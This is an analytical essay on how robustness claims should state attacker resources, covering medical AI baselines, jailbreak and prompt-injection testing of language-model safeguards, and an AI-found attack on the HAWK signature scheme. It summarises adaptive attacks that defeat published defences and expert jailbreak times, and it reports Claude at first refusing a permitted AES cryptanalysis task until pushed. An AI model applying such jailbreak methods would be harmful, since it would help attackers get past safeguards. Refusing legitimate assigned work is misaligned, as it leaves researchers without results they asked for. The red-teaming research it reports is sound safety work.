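Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that "it works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". The model's lead over the better physician shrank from 11.8 points to 2.7, or two patients out of 76, as more information came in. Two physicians are also too few to represent human experts. Nori and colleagues cite a 2024 preprint of this study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. Science published the study in 2026 under a title without the word "superhuman".

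Better diagnoses may not lead to healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya, where 103 clinical officers used their normal electronic records with or without a language model. Among more than 9,000 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinician had the model and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few failures, even a very good assistant had little room to improve the result. Still, to show that AI improves routine care, researchers need trials like this more than another set of difficult cases.

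### What studies report about their human participants

Readers can choose between baselines only if researchers report what participants were allowed to use. In Kang and colleagues' audit of image-question benchmarks, 47 of the 49 benchmarks with a human baseline gave a numerical score, but only V\* gave the screen resolution. The audit recorded details such as how researchers recruited participants and where they tested them, but it had no separate entry for the tools participants could use.

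*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, does cover tools. Under the standard, developers should report how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details were missing from all of them.

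Developers run many of the tests in this field to find out whether a model would help someone make a weapon. If a person could find the same information with a search engine, a model that beats unaided people may not add much to the danger.

Microsoft's paper is better than most in this respect. Nori and colleagues report the doctors' experience, countries and type of practice, the time they took, what they spent on tests and which tools they could not use. King and Nori's announcement is less helpful. They write in the opening paragraph that the system made correct diagnoses at more than four times the rate of experienced physicians, but they mention only much further down, in a section about future plans, that those physicians worked without textbooks, colleagues or AI.

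## Testing language-model safeguards with people, tools and AI attackers

Unlike the participants in the medical studies, some users of language models try to make the AI fail, and a model with enough knowledge of biology or computer security could help them make a weapon or break into a network. Developers therefore add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. A claim that these safeguards hold is a robustness claim, so testing it requires attackers, and the result depends on the resources those attackers have.

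### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an early experiment that compared attackers with and without a tool. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment, which used a filter for a story-writing program. The program read three sentences and added a fourth, and the filter had to reject the new sentence if a character was injured in it. The team chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them.

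The filter was a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The team trained the first version on 166,210 labelled story excerpts. They then used adversarial training, which means finding inputs that fool a model and training it on them. Over three rounds, they added 1,492 examples written by hand by contractors, 12,514 paraphrases generated by the language model GPT-3, and 4,904 examples that contractors made with a search tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

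The researchers then timed contractors as they looked for failures in the first and last versions. The table shows the average time per failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

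Training multiplied the time contractors needed to beat the classifier by 2.2 without the tool and 2.0 with it, so testing under either condition would have shown that training helped. But the tool removed much of the added protection. Training added 24 minutes to the time an unaided contractor needed, and the tool cut 18 minutes from that longer time. The trained classifier therefore lasted only six minutes longer against someone with the tool than the untrained one had lasted against someone without it.

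An ordinary accuracy test would have shown none of this. Of about 100,000 random excerpts, 2,447 contained injuries, and each version of the classifier missed two or three of them. Finding one failure in the first version would have meant reading about 50,000 random excerpts, while a contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes.

A few months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* said that the team's first announcement had been too positive and that the classifier was not really robust. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline and only implied an injury, partly because the instructions rewarded contractors for getting the lowest possible score on anything that still counted as one. One of the researchers later used the tool to write an unmistakably gruesome example in about 40 minutes, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing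 an injury. The 26 minutes in the table is therefore the time to find a fairly mild failure. Redwood suspects that the tool helps much more with severe failures, but it did not time contractors on those.

The team also suspects that the classifier partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples. If so, the doubling exaggerates how well the classifier would resist an attacker with a different style. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could keep reusing simple tactics that worked.

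Many of the failures probably occurred because the classifier was a small model that did not understand the text. Redwood calls that a capability failure, but it counts against robustness too. Other contractors confirmed that the examples made with the tool contained injuries. The classifier was therefore not human-robust, because it missed injuries that people of ordinary skill would have caught.

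### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

Redwood's contractors could see the classifier's score and change their approach, but many developers of later defences tested only against fixed lists of attacks that had worked on earlier models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried adaptive attacks on 12 such defences. Some target jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. Others target prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads while working for someone else.

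For most of the 12 defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence let through 2% of the attacks in a standard fixed test but 96% of the adaptive attacks. In the team's main automated method, a program made an attempt, observed the result and used it to choose the next attempt, up to 800 times per scenario.

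The results for GPT-5 Mini show how little a fixed test can reveal. The model worked as an agent in a simulated office, handling messages, files and travel bookings. The second and third columns show how often each kind of attack succeeded, and the last shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Defence added | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
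| None | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| Model Armor | 0% | 56% | 61% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 75% |
| MELON | 0% | 71% | 66% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 75% | 77% |
| Protect AI | 0% | 81% | 42% |

The fixed attack never worked, even when the model had no added defence, so a developer could have attached a useless filter to GPT-5 Mini and truthfully reported that no attack got through. The adaptive search does show differences between the defences. With about 80 scenarios per row, differences of less than roughly 14 points could be due to chance, but Spotlighting, PIGuard and Model Armor seem to have helped. PIGuard also made the agent noticeably worse at its ordinary work. Spotlighting did not, but it gave almost no protection to Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the search succeeded in 99% of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger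 budget would raise the success rates against GPT-5 Mini too.

A fixed test overstates robustness because its attacks cannot respond to the defence. Suppose a defence stops all 500 attacks on a public list. If future attacks were random draws from the same source, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of them would succeed, because a defence with a failure rate of 0.6% would have only a 5% chance of stopping all 500:

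*0.994^500 ≈ 0.05*

But real attackers try something else when an attack fails and can reuse whatever works, rather than drawing at random from the list. The developer may also have trained the defence on attacks like those on the list, in which case the test mainly measures how well the defence learned those attacks. Similarly, the nine-round version of KataGo beat every adversary it had trained against and then lost to a new one.

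The attacker's knowledge also affects the success rate. When MELON protected the model Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% of the time with MELON's published description and code. A claim about MELON's robustness is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies what information the attacker had.

### Five hundred people and $20,000

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with 40 prompt-injection challenges and $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people entered, and together they beat every challenge. The organisers did not tell them which challenges had a defence.

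Most individual attempts failed. When MELON protected one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without it. By that average, MELON looks like an excellent defence. But if each attempt has a 0.4% chance of success, 500 independent attempts have a good chance of producing at least one:

*1 − 0.996^500 ≈ 87%*

The real attempts were not independent, and contestants also won points for short entries, which may have lowered their success rate. The calculation still shows how a defence can stop nearly every attempt and yet fail when many people attack it. Anyone who learns of the successful attempt can then use it.

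### Measuring safeguards in expert hours

If a determined attacker can get past nearly every defence, a customer needs to know how much work that takes. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence worked at all, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power. They did not try to measure how much work an attack requires.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, records how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests. They found one in every system they tested. Getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took an expert ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on another released six months later.

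The two times measure slightly different things. In the first test, the expert used a weakness that was already public, so the ten minutes excludes the time someone else spent discovering it. The seven hours in the second test includes the search, because the expert had to develop a new attack.

The increase is still progress, because it suggests that attacks already in circulation no longer worked well enough. But only the first attacker needs the seven hours, so a developer who reports expert time should list the time to find an attack separately from the time to use it.

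The time an expert needs to break a model's safeguards also varies with the kind of request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A developer who called a model "robust" after testing only its biological safeguards could overestimate the time needed to break the others by a factor of 30. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Their developers also cannot repair copies already downloaded.

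Another weakness of the measure is that it depends on the expert. Redwood averaged the times of several contractors and could calculate a margin of error, but a single specialist's time might reflect a lucky first idea or long experience with a similar model. Hours of work also leave out computation, just as the GPU-days in the KataGo studies left out human knowledge. An expert can start a large automated search in very little time, but running it may cost a lot of money.

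### A price for each model

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, measures the cost in dollars. Adam Gleave and Kellin Pelrine, who had worked on the KataGo attacks, helped design its test. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues ran the same 1,500 attacks against four leading models in July 2026. Software made 1,000 of the attacks by combining mostly public techniques at random, and experts put together the other 500 from the same collection of techniques. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

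| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The experts made only half as many attacks, so their advantage is larger than it first appears. Against Grok, 77% of their attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, a 12-fold difference. Against Gemini, the difference was about 26-fold. In the experiments on medicine and other work, adding a person often made a strong AI's results worse, but here the experts had a lot to add because the software could not judge which combinations were promising.

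Timm and colleagues found that the experts mostly exploited the same weak areas that the random attacks had revealed. A cheap random search may therefore be a reasonable way to find weak safeguards, though it greatly understates how often an expert would succeed. The dollar figures in the table apply only to random search, so they don't show what an expert would spend.

New versions do not always improve in every area. The expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, an earlier model, and none on Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3, or worse, in the other four areas, so a general claim that its safeguards had improved would have been misleading outside biology.

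The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good results, but they come from a fixed test, which was large and varied but deliberately excluded attacks that learn from the target's responses. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore describes the $14,000 as the least an attacker would probably spend searching "in this way". An attacker with a better method might spend less. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

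Two earlier models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, show why the exclusion matters. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for either model in its test. But Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The safeguards may have changed between the two tests, so the results do not necessarily conflict. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most of the attacks, including nearly all the fixed ones that disguised a request. Adaptive attacks caused most of the remaining failures.

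FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard, which is the right way to use it. A model that fails has a weakness that someone can easily find. Passing rules out a large set of known attacks, but the developer still needs to test the model against people and programs that can adapt.

### Are AI attackers better than people?

Red teaming means testing a system by having people or programs try to make it fail. Developers increasingly use programs. OpenAI reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older data-centre GPU, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That is about 29,000 GPU-days, many times what any of the KataGo adversaries used, though the chips differ. OpenAI also used human experts and outside testers.

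Nasr and colleagues offer the most direct comparison between the two kinds of attacker. They gave 29 of their scenarios to both the contestants and the automated search. The search succeeded in 69% of these, and at least one person succeeded in every scenario, but the human result combines many people's attempts while the search's comes from a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two.

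In 2025 the program was already about as good as a very good contestant, and a crowd was better than either. The crowd's advantage probably came partly from its size and variety. Results varied a lot between runs of the search, so several independent runs would probably have narrowed the gap. The contestants also chose how much effort to spend on each scenario, so their individual scores are hard to compare with those of a program that had the same budget every time.

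These results are more than a year old, and both models and attack methods have improved since. AISI's February 2026 announcement suggests that automated attacks are now a serious threat even to strong safeguards, but it does not show that they beat the best people using the same software. Testing that would require giving the same target and budget to people alone, the program alone, and people with the program. FAR.AI's test compared two of these groups, software alone and experts directing software, and the experts made a large difference. But that software chose at random, so a program that learns from its failures might gain much less from their help.

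### When the target is more capable than the attacker

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found some evidence that models become harder to fool simply by becoming more intelligent. They had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. They measured the models' general ability with MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test of knowledge and reasoning.

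Models with higher scores were better attackers. They were also generally harder to attack, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. For each target, the researchers fitted a curve of this form:

*ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × gap*

Here *p* is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds, and the gap is the attacker's ability minus the target's. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the target. In an invented example where *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, an attacker as able as the target succeeds 50% of the time. The success rate is 27% when the gap is −1 and 12% when it is −2.

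Panfilov and colleagues used the trend to predict that human attackers' success would keep falling as models improved. They represented a human attacker by a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%.

By contrast, AISI found that differences in models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted human attacks from a public contest (R² = 0.097). It concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

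The two results conflict less than they appear to. Panfilov and colleagues' highest R² for targets, 0.83, excludes four early Llama models that were much more robust than their ability would predict. The researchers attribute this robustness to heavy safety training, which agrees with AISI's conclusion. They also gave every target the same safety instructions, which removed some of the differences between developers that AISI was measuring. Their targets ranged from a tiny model to some of the best of early 2025, and ability is likely to predict robustness better across such a wide range than among models that are all fairly strong.

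AISI's finding is more useful to a developer deciding whether to release a particular model. Greater ability may have made the model harder to attack, but the developer cannot assume so. AISI notes that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands a language that its separate monitoring model does not.

The forecast about people also assumes that the attacker's ability stays the same. That may be reasonable for a person working alone, but a person with an AI assistant gets better as the assistant improves. Panfilov and colleagues accept this, warning that as open models improve, they will endanger systems already in use. If attackers can always get a tool that is only a few months behind the target, the gap between attacker and target may stop growing.

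### Do expert testers exaggerate the risk?

A developer could fairly object that few real attackers resemble these testers. AISI's experts find jailbreaks for a living, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. The contestants competed for $20,000, and some of Nasr and colleagues' programs had access to a defence's internal scores. OpenAI's automated search used more computing power than almost any individual could afford. If the resulting headline is that every model fails, the public may think that anyone can get dangerous help from any of them.

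AISI points out that a model's compliance with a harmful request does not show that its answer is accurate or that a novice could use it. Someone with a correct answer may still lack the materials or skill to act on it. This is a good reason to describe a jailbreak as a failure of the safeguards and to test separately how much danger it creates.

The objection is strongest when the likely harm is small and the attackers are casual. If a shop worries that customers will get its chatbot to say something rude, it mainly needs to know what an ordinary customer can do in a few minutes. A developer worried about biological weapons has to consider the rare person who will spend weeks on the problem, because one success could be catastrophic. Such a person can also try several models, so a $14,000 cost to jailbreak one model offers no protection against them if an equally useful model costs $58 to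 jailbreak.

Where the objection is right about today's attackers, it may not stay right for long. An attack that takes a lot of work to find can spread to people who did none of that work, as the ring attack did in Go after a program discovered it. The ten-minute jailbreak in AISI's first test relied on a weakness that was already public, and FAR.AI took most of its techniques from public sources. Redwood's contractors were not security specialists, yet a simple tool cut the time they needed by more than a third.

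The AI models that attackers can use are also getting better and cheaper. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. These tasks did not measure skill at attacking safeguards, but Panfilov and colleagues' results suggest that more capable models are usually better at that too.

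A safeguard that takes seven hours to break is still useful. It stops people who give up after an hour, and it gives the developer a chance to notice repeated attempts. A developer that hosts its own model can also fix a weakness before many people learn about it. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay widespread misuse long enough for governments and companies to prepare.

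Developers should therefore report results by level of effort instead of choosing one kind of attacker to represent them all. For GPT-5.5, the published results already allow a rough version:

| Attackers' effort | Result for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Random combinations of known techniques | No universal jailbreak found |
| The same techniques, combined by experts | No universal jailbreak found |
| AISI's experts, developing their own attack | Universal jailbreak for cyber requests |

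The model would look safe to a reader who saw only the first two rows and defenceless to one who saw only the last. A complete report would also list the hours, computing power and access used for each row, and give separate results for biology and other areas. It would date each test, because an attack that takes an expert to develop this year may be in a free program next year.

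## HAWK: security stated as the cost of an attack

Cryptographers have long described a cipher's robustness by how much work it would take to break, rather than calling it unbreakable. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Cryptographers still assume that the attacker knows the whole design, and they also assume that the attacker has powerful computers.

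### Strength in bits

A scheme has *n* bits of security if the best known attack on it takes about 2^*n* operations. Each extra bit doubles the work, so losing half the bits is far worse than it sounds. Take a scheme with 128 bits and a computer that performs 10^18 operations a second, about as fast as the largest supercomputers:

- 128 bits: 2^128 ÷ 10^18 ≈ 3.4 × 10^20 seconds, or about 11 trillion years
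- 64 bits: 2^64 ÷ 10^18 ≈ 18 seconds

An attack that merely halved the work would leave 127 bits, and the attacker would still need more than five trillion years.

When a claim of *n*-bit security is put in the general form given earlier, A is everyone, T is any computer, and B is anything well short of 2^*n* operations. Q depends on the task; someone attacking a signature scheme, for example, can see the public key. Few claims about AI systems are this complete, but the number of bits still depends on which attacks people know about. In July 2026 a new attack sharply reduced that number for a scheme called HAWK.

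### A candidate under review

HAWK is a digital signature scheme. The signer uses a secret key to sign, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who works out the secret key from the public key can forge the signer's signature.

A large quantum computer could break most of the signature schemes now in use, so in 2022 NIST, the US standards agency, asked for new ones that would resist it. HAWK, one of the candidates, was fast and had short signatures. NIST moved it into the second round after more than a year of evaluation (Moody, 2024, *Announcement of the Onarmp Round 2 Candidates*). NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) followed after another 18 months. HAWK had therefore survived at least two and a half years of public review, somewhat more than the two years most accounts give.

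NIST encouraged researchers to try to break the candidates and to look for errors in their security proofs (Liu, 2025, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*). A participant in the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quoted NIST's view that a primary challenge for HAWK would be understanding its "relatively novel security assumptions".

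Those assumptions concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK's secret key is a convenient description of a grid, and its public key is a disguised description of the same grid. HAWK's designers, Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, used a model of known attacks and their own experiments to estimate how hard it would be to recover the secret key from the public key. For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions they proposed for use, they estimated that this would take about 2^150 gates, or elementary logic operations.

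### Sixty hours and $100,000

On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a better attack on HAWK. An Anthropic researcher had found it with Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not generally released. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Several copies of the model worked together, with mathematical software and access to published research. The researcher mostly helped with project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

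The attack uses a hidden symmetry in HAWK's grids. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could find such a symmetry efficiently could use it to recover the key, but they had not worked out whether HAWK's grids had one that could be found. Claude found one, which reduces the hardest part of the attack to a problem about half the size.

*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) calculates the effect on the two versions of HAWK that the designers had proposed for use. The table gives the cost of an attack in bits, counting gates.

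| Version | Designers' estimate | Upper bound with the new attack | Likely cost with the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 150 | 108 | About 81 |
| HAWK-1024 | 288 | 182 | About 147 |

The upper bound relies on a proof of how many times the attacker has to repeat the hardest step. The likely cost relies on rules of thumb about how well the software performs, as the designers' estimate did. Anthropic's statement that the attack cut HAWK's key strength in half fits the last column well. By the upper bound, HAWK-512 lost only 28% of its bits of security, but even that reduces the computation needed for an attack by a factor of about four trillion.

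### Was the attack practical?

Straznickas and Weis recovered two secret keys for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a target for attackers. Each recovery took a few hours on one 96-core server. Nobody had proposed HAWK-256 for real use, and nobody was using any version of HAWK to protect real data.

Anthropic says that the larger versions remain impractical to attack. On the computer imagined above, and counting each gate as one operation, 2^108 gates would take about 10 million years, while the likely figure of about 2^81 would take less than four weeks. The comparison understates the attacker's work, because the estimate leaves out moving data in and out of memory. Straznickas and Weis also did not attempt the attack on HAWK-512. Still, a scheme meant to protect signatures for decades needs a much larger margin.

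The figures for HAWK-256 also show that an estimate in bits means little unless the counting method is given. Anthropic reports a drop from 64 bits to 38. Straznickas and Weis get the same 38 from a simple formula for the hardest step, but when they count gates, a single run of that step comes to 52 bits. The 38 and the 52 describe the same attack, and comparing the 38 with the 108 for HAWK-512 would mix different units.

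### The designers withdraw

The HAWK team withdrew the scheme on 29 July, about 17 hours after the public announcement, according to Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026). Anthropic had shown the designers the attack in June, so they had longer than 17 hours to consider it.

Léo Ducas, one of the designers, explained the decision in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). He said that HAWK was not completely broken and that people could still use it securely, but not efficiently enough to compete with other schemes. The team had pushed the design towards maximum efficiency and gone "one step too far". In his blog post *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green notes that doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but that HAWK's whole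 justification was that it was more efficient than the alternatives.

The attack ended HAWK's candidacy even though it did not make forgery possible on any version intended for use. A developer who tested only for successful forgeries would have found nothing wrong. Because the designers had stated HAWK's strength as a number, anyone could see the damage long before an attacker could exploit it.

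### Would people have found it anyway?

People would probably have found the attack soon anyway. Ducas said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of them, thought only one modest step was missing. A person working separately reached similar results later the same week. Green points out that the attack extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Qtonic Quantum also describes a weaker attack that used a different method. Another researcher had produced it with GPT-5.6 and written it up by 17 July.

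A month earlier, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) had described an attack by human researchers that would have been far more damaging if four unproved assumptions held. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, recounts trying to implement it with two AI models. After about two days, the experiments pointed to a problem with one of the assumptions. The attack depended on a guess succeeding reasonably often, but when the size of the scheme doubled, a number that governs the odds grew about 360-fold. Cong Ling, one of the researchers behind the failed attack, wrote afterwards that AI had outpaced his group twice, once in finding an attack on HAWK and once in finding the mistake in theirs.

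Specialists had been close to finding the attack on HAWK for some time, and a researcher from outside the field found it first, in 60 hours. HAWK is therefore better evidence that AI has changed who can find attacks than that AI can find attacks beyond the reach of human experts, for which it is poor evidence.

### Running an attack and discovering one

HAWK's security claim already covered any attacker with less computing than the stated amount, even one with a thousand supercomputers. But the 150 bits measured only the computing needed to run the best known attack, and which attacks people had found depended on the tools they had searched with.

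Claude discovered the attack on HAWK, and a server running other software carried it out. Someone who wants to break another HAWK-256 key can download the published code and needs only the server. Claude and the server are both preparation tools in the sense used earlier, because the attacker finishes with them before forging a signature. However, the work of discovery is done only once, while every new key requires more server time.

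HAWK kept some protection after the attack on it was published because breaking each key still takes a large computation. By contrast, Kellin Pelrine could run the ring attack on KataGo in his head once a program had discovered it.

Estimates of how secure a scheme is changed long before AI was used to look for attacks. SIKE, another candidate for a NIST standard, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. Le, Bros and colleagues (2026), in *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, cut the estimated security of one version of SNOVA, a rival of HAWK, from 310 bits to about 181. A security estimate in bits is a forecast that nobody will find a much better attack, and its reliability depends on how hard people have already looked.

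The same model made far less progress against a scheme that people had studied for longer. AES, which NIST adopted in 2001, is the most widely used cipher of its kind. Its 128-bit version encrypts data in ten rounds, and researchers practise attacks on versions with fewer. For about the same cost as the HAWK attack, Claude made the best known attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, which removes about eight to ten bits of security. The attacker would still need the encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages under the same key, which is infeasible in practice, and the attack does not work on all ten rounds.

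Claude at first refused to try, saying that AES was too well studied to improve on. The researcher had to tell it repeatedly to look for something new. A tester who stopped at the refusal might have reported that the model found no weakness, although it had hardly looked. A report of a failed search should therefore include the model's name, instructions and budget.

Designers can now run such a search before they publish a scheme. The Hacker News (2026) describes CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks that measure how well models break ciphers. Five models each broke between 65% and 86% of its easier schemes, and between 6 and 12 of the full-strength ones. But a search that found nothing would not guarantee that an attack takes some minimum amount of work, whereas the exact calculation for the poker program Cepheus did provide a guarantee. Checking an attack that a model finds can also be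 slow. Claude discovered the AES attack in a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it.

A more careful claim for HAWK-512 would have been that, as of February 2025, the best attack known to human specialists required about 2^150 gates. That claim would still be true after the new attack, and readers would have known to check whether anyone had since searched with better tools. The date also matters for schemes already in use. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that Claude has found a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two existing standards, though both remain secure against it.

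### Minutes against a list of tools

Safe makers name the tools their claims cover. UL, an American testing company, rates burglary-resistant safes under its UL 687 standard. A TL-15 safe must resist hand tools, drills, grinding points and prying equipment for 15 minutes. A TL-30 safe must last 30 minutes, and the testers may also use power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. For a TRTL-30 safe, they may add a cutting torch.

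The testers know how the safe is built, much as cryptographers assume an attacker knows a system's design. The clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe, so the rating measures how long an attack takes to carry out and excludes the time spent discovering and planning it.

A buyer can see what the rating does not cover. A TL-30 safe may give way to a torch in under 30 minutes. The ordinary TL-30 label also applies only to the door and front face, so it doesn't cover an attack through the back. Manufacturers need a separate label to advertise protection on all six sides.

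Developers of AI systems could easily copy the list of tools and the time limit used in safe ratings, and the expert hours that testers report for chatbots already resemble those ratings. But a burglar who has cut open one TL-15 safe still has to cut open the next, so a safe rating can leave out the effort of finding a method. For a jailbreak that anyone can reuse in seconds, finding it may be most of the effort.

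### Scoring an attack

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems, cover more of the attacker's resources. Version 3.1 of the evaluation manual gives points for five things: the time an attack takes, the attacker's expertise, their knowledge of the product, their access to it, and their equipment. More points mean a harder attack. The total determines the "attack potential" that the attacker needs:

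| Points | Attack potential needed |
|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate |
| 20–24 | High |
| 25 or more | Beyond high |

The Common Criteria do not assess the strength of cryptographic algorithms, so HAWK would be outside their scope. The ring attack on KataGo makes a better example. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, which would be about 89 days on 25 GPUs. A reasonable score might look like this:

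| Factor | Discovering the attack | Using it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to three months: 10 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the program | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 20 | 3 |

An attacker needed high potential to beat KataGo this way before anyone knew about the ring, but a good amateur needed only basic potential afterwards, though the program had not changed. An evaluator who published only one of these totals would mislead readers about the other situation. European guidance for smart cards scores identifying an attack separately from exploiting it, but then adds the two scores. For an AI system, keeping the scores separate would be better, as with expert hours for chatbots.

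The headings carry over well to AI systems. The attacks on KataGo and the MELON defence showed that access and knowledge matter. A developer who reports only expert hours would also see from the headings that equipment should be included.

The points system suits attacks on AI less well. It counts the days an attack takes, but an attacker with more GPUs can finish sooner. With 250 GPUs instead of 25, the same training would have taken about nine days and scored two points for time instead of ten. The manual classes hundreds of linked PCs as "specialised" equipment, so the equipment score would probably not have changed. The total would have fallen from 20 to 12, or from high to enhanced-basic, for the same amount of computation. Evaluators of AI systems should report the amount of computation, as the KataGo researchers did.

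Expertise and equipment are also hard to score separately when the equipment supplies the expertise. The researcher who worked on HAWK did not need to specialize in lattices because Claude could read the specialists' papers and build on them. If someone attacked an AI system with a similar model that was unreleased, an evaluator might count the model as "bespoke" equipment, worth seven points. Once anyone could subscribe to the model, it would count as standard equipment, worth none. The evaluator would then have to rescore the system, even if its developer had not changed it.
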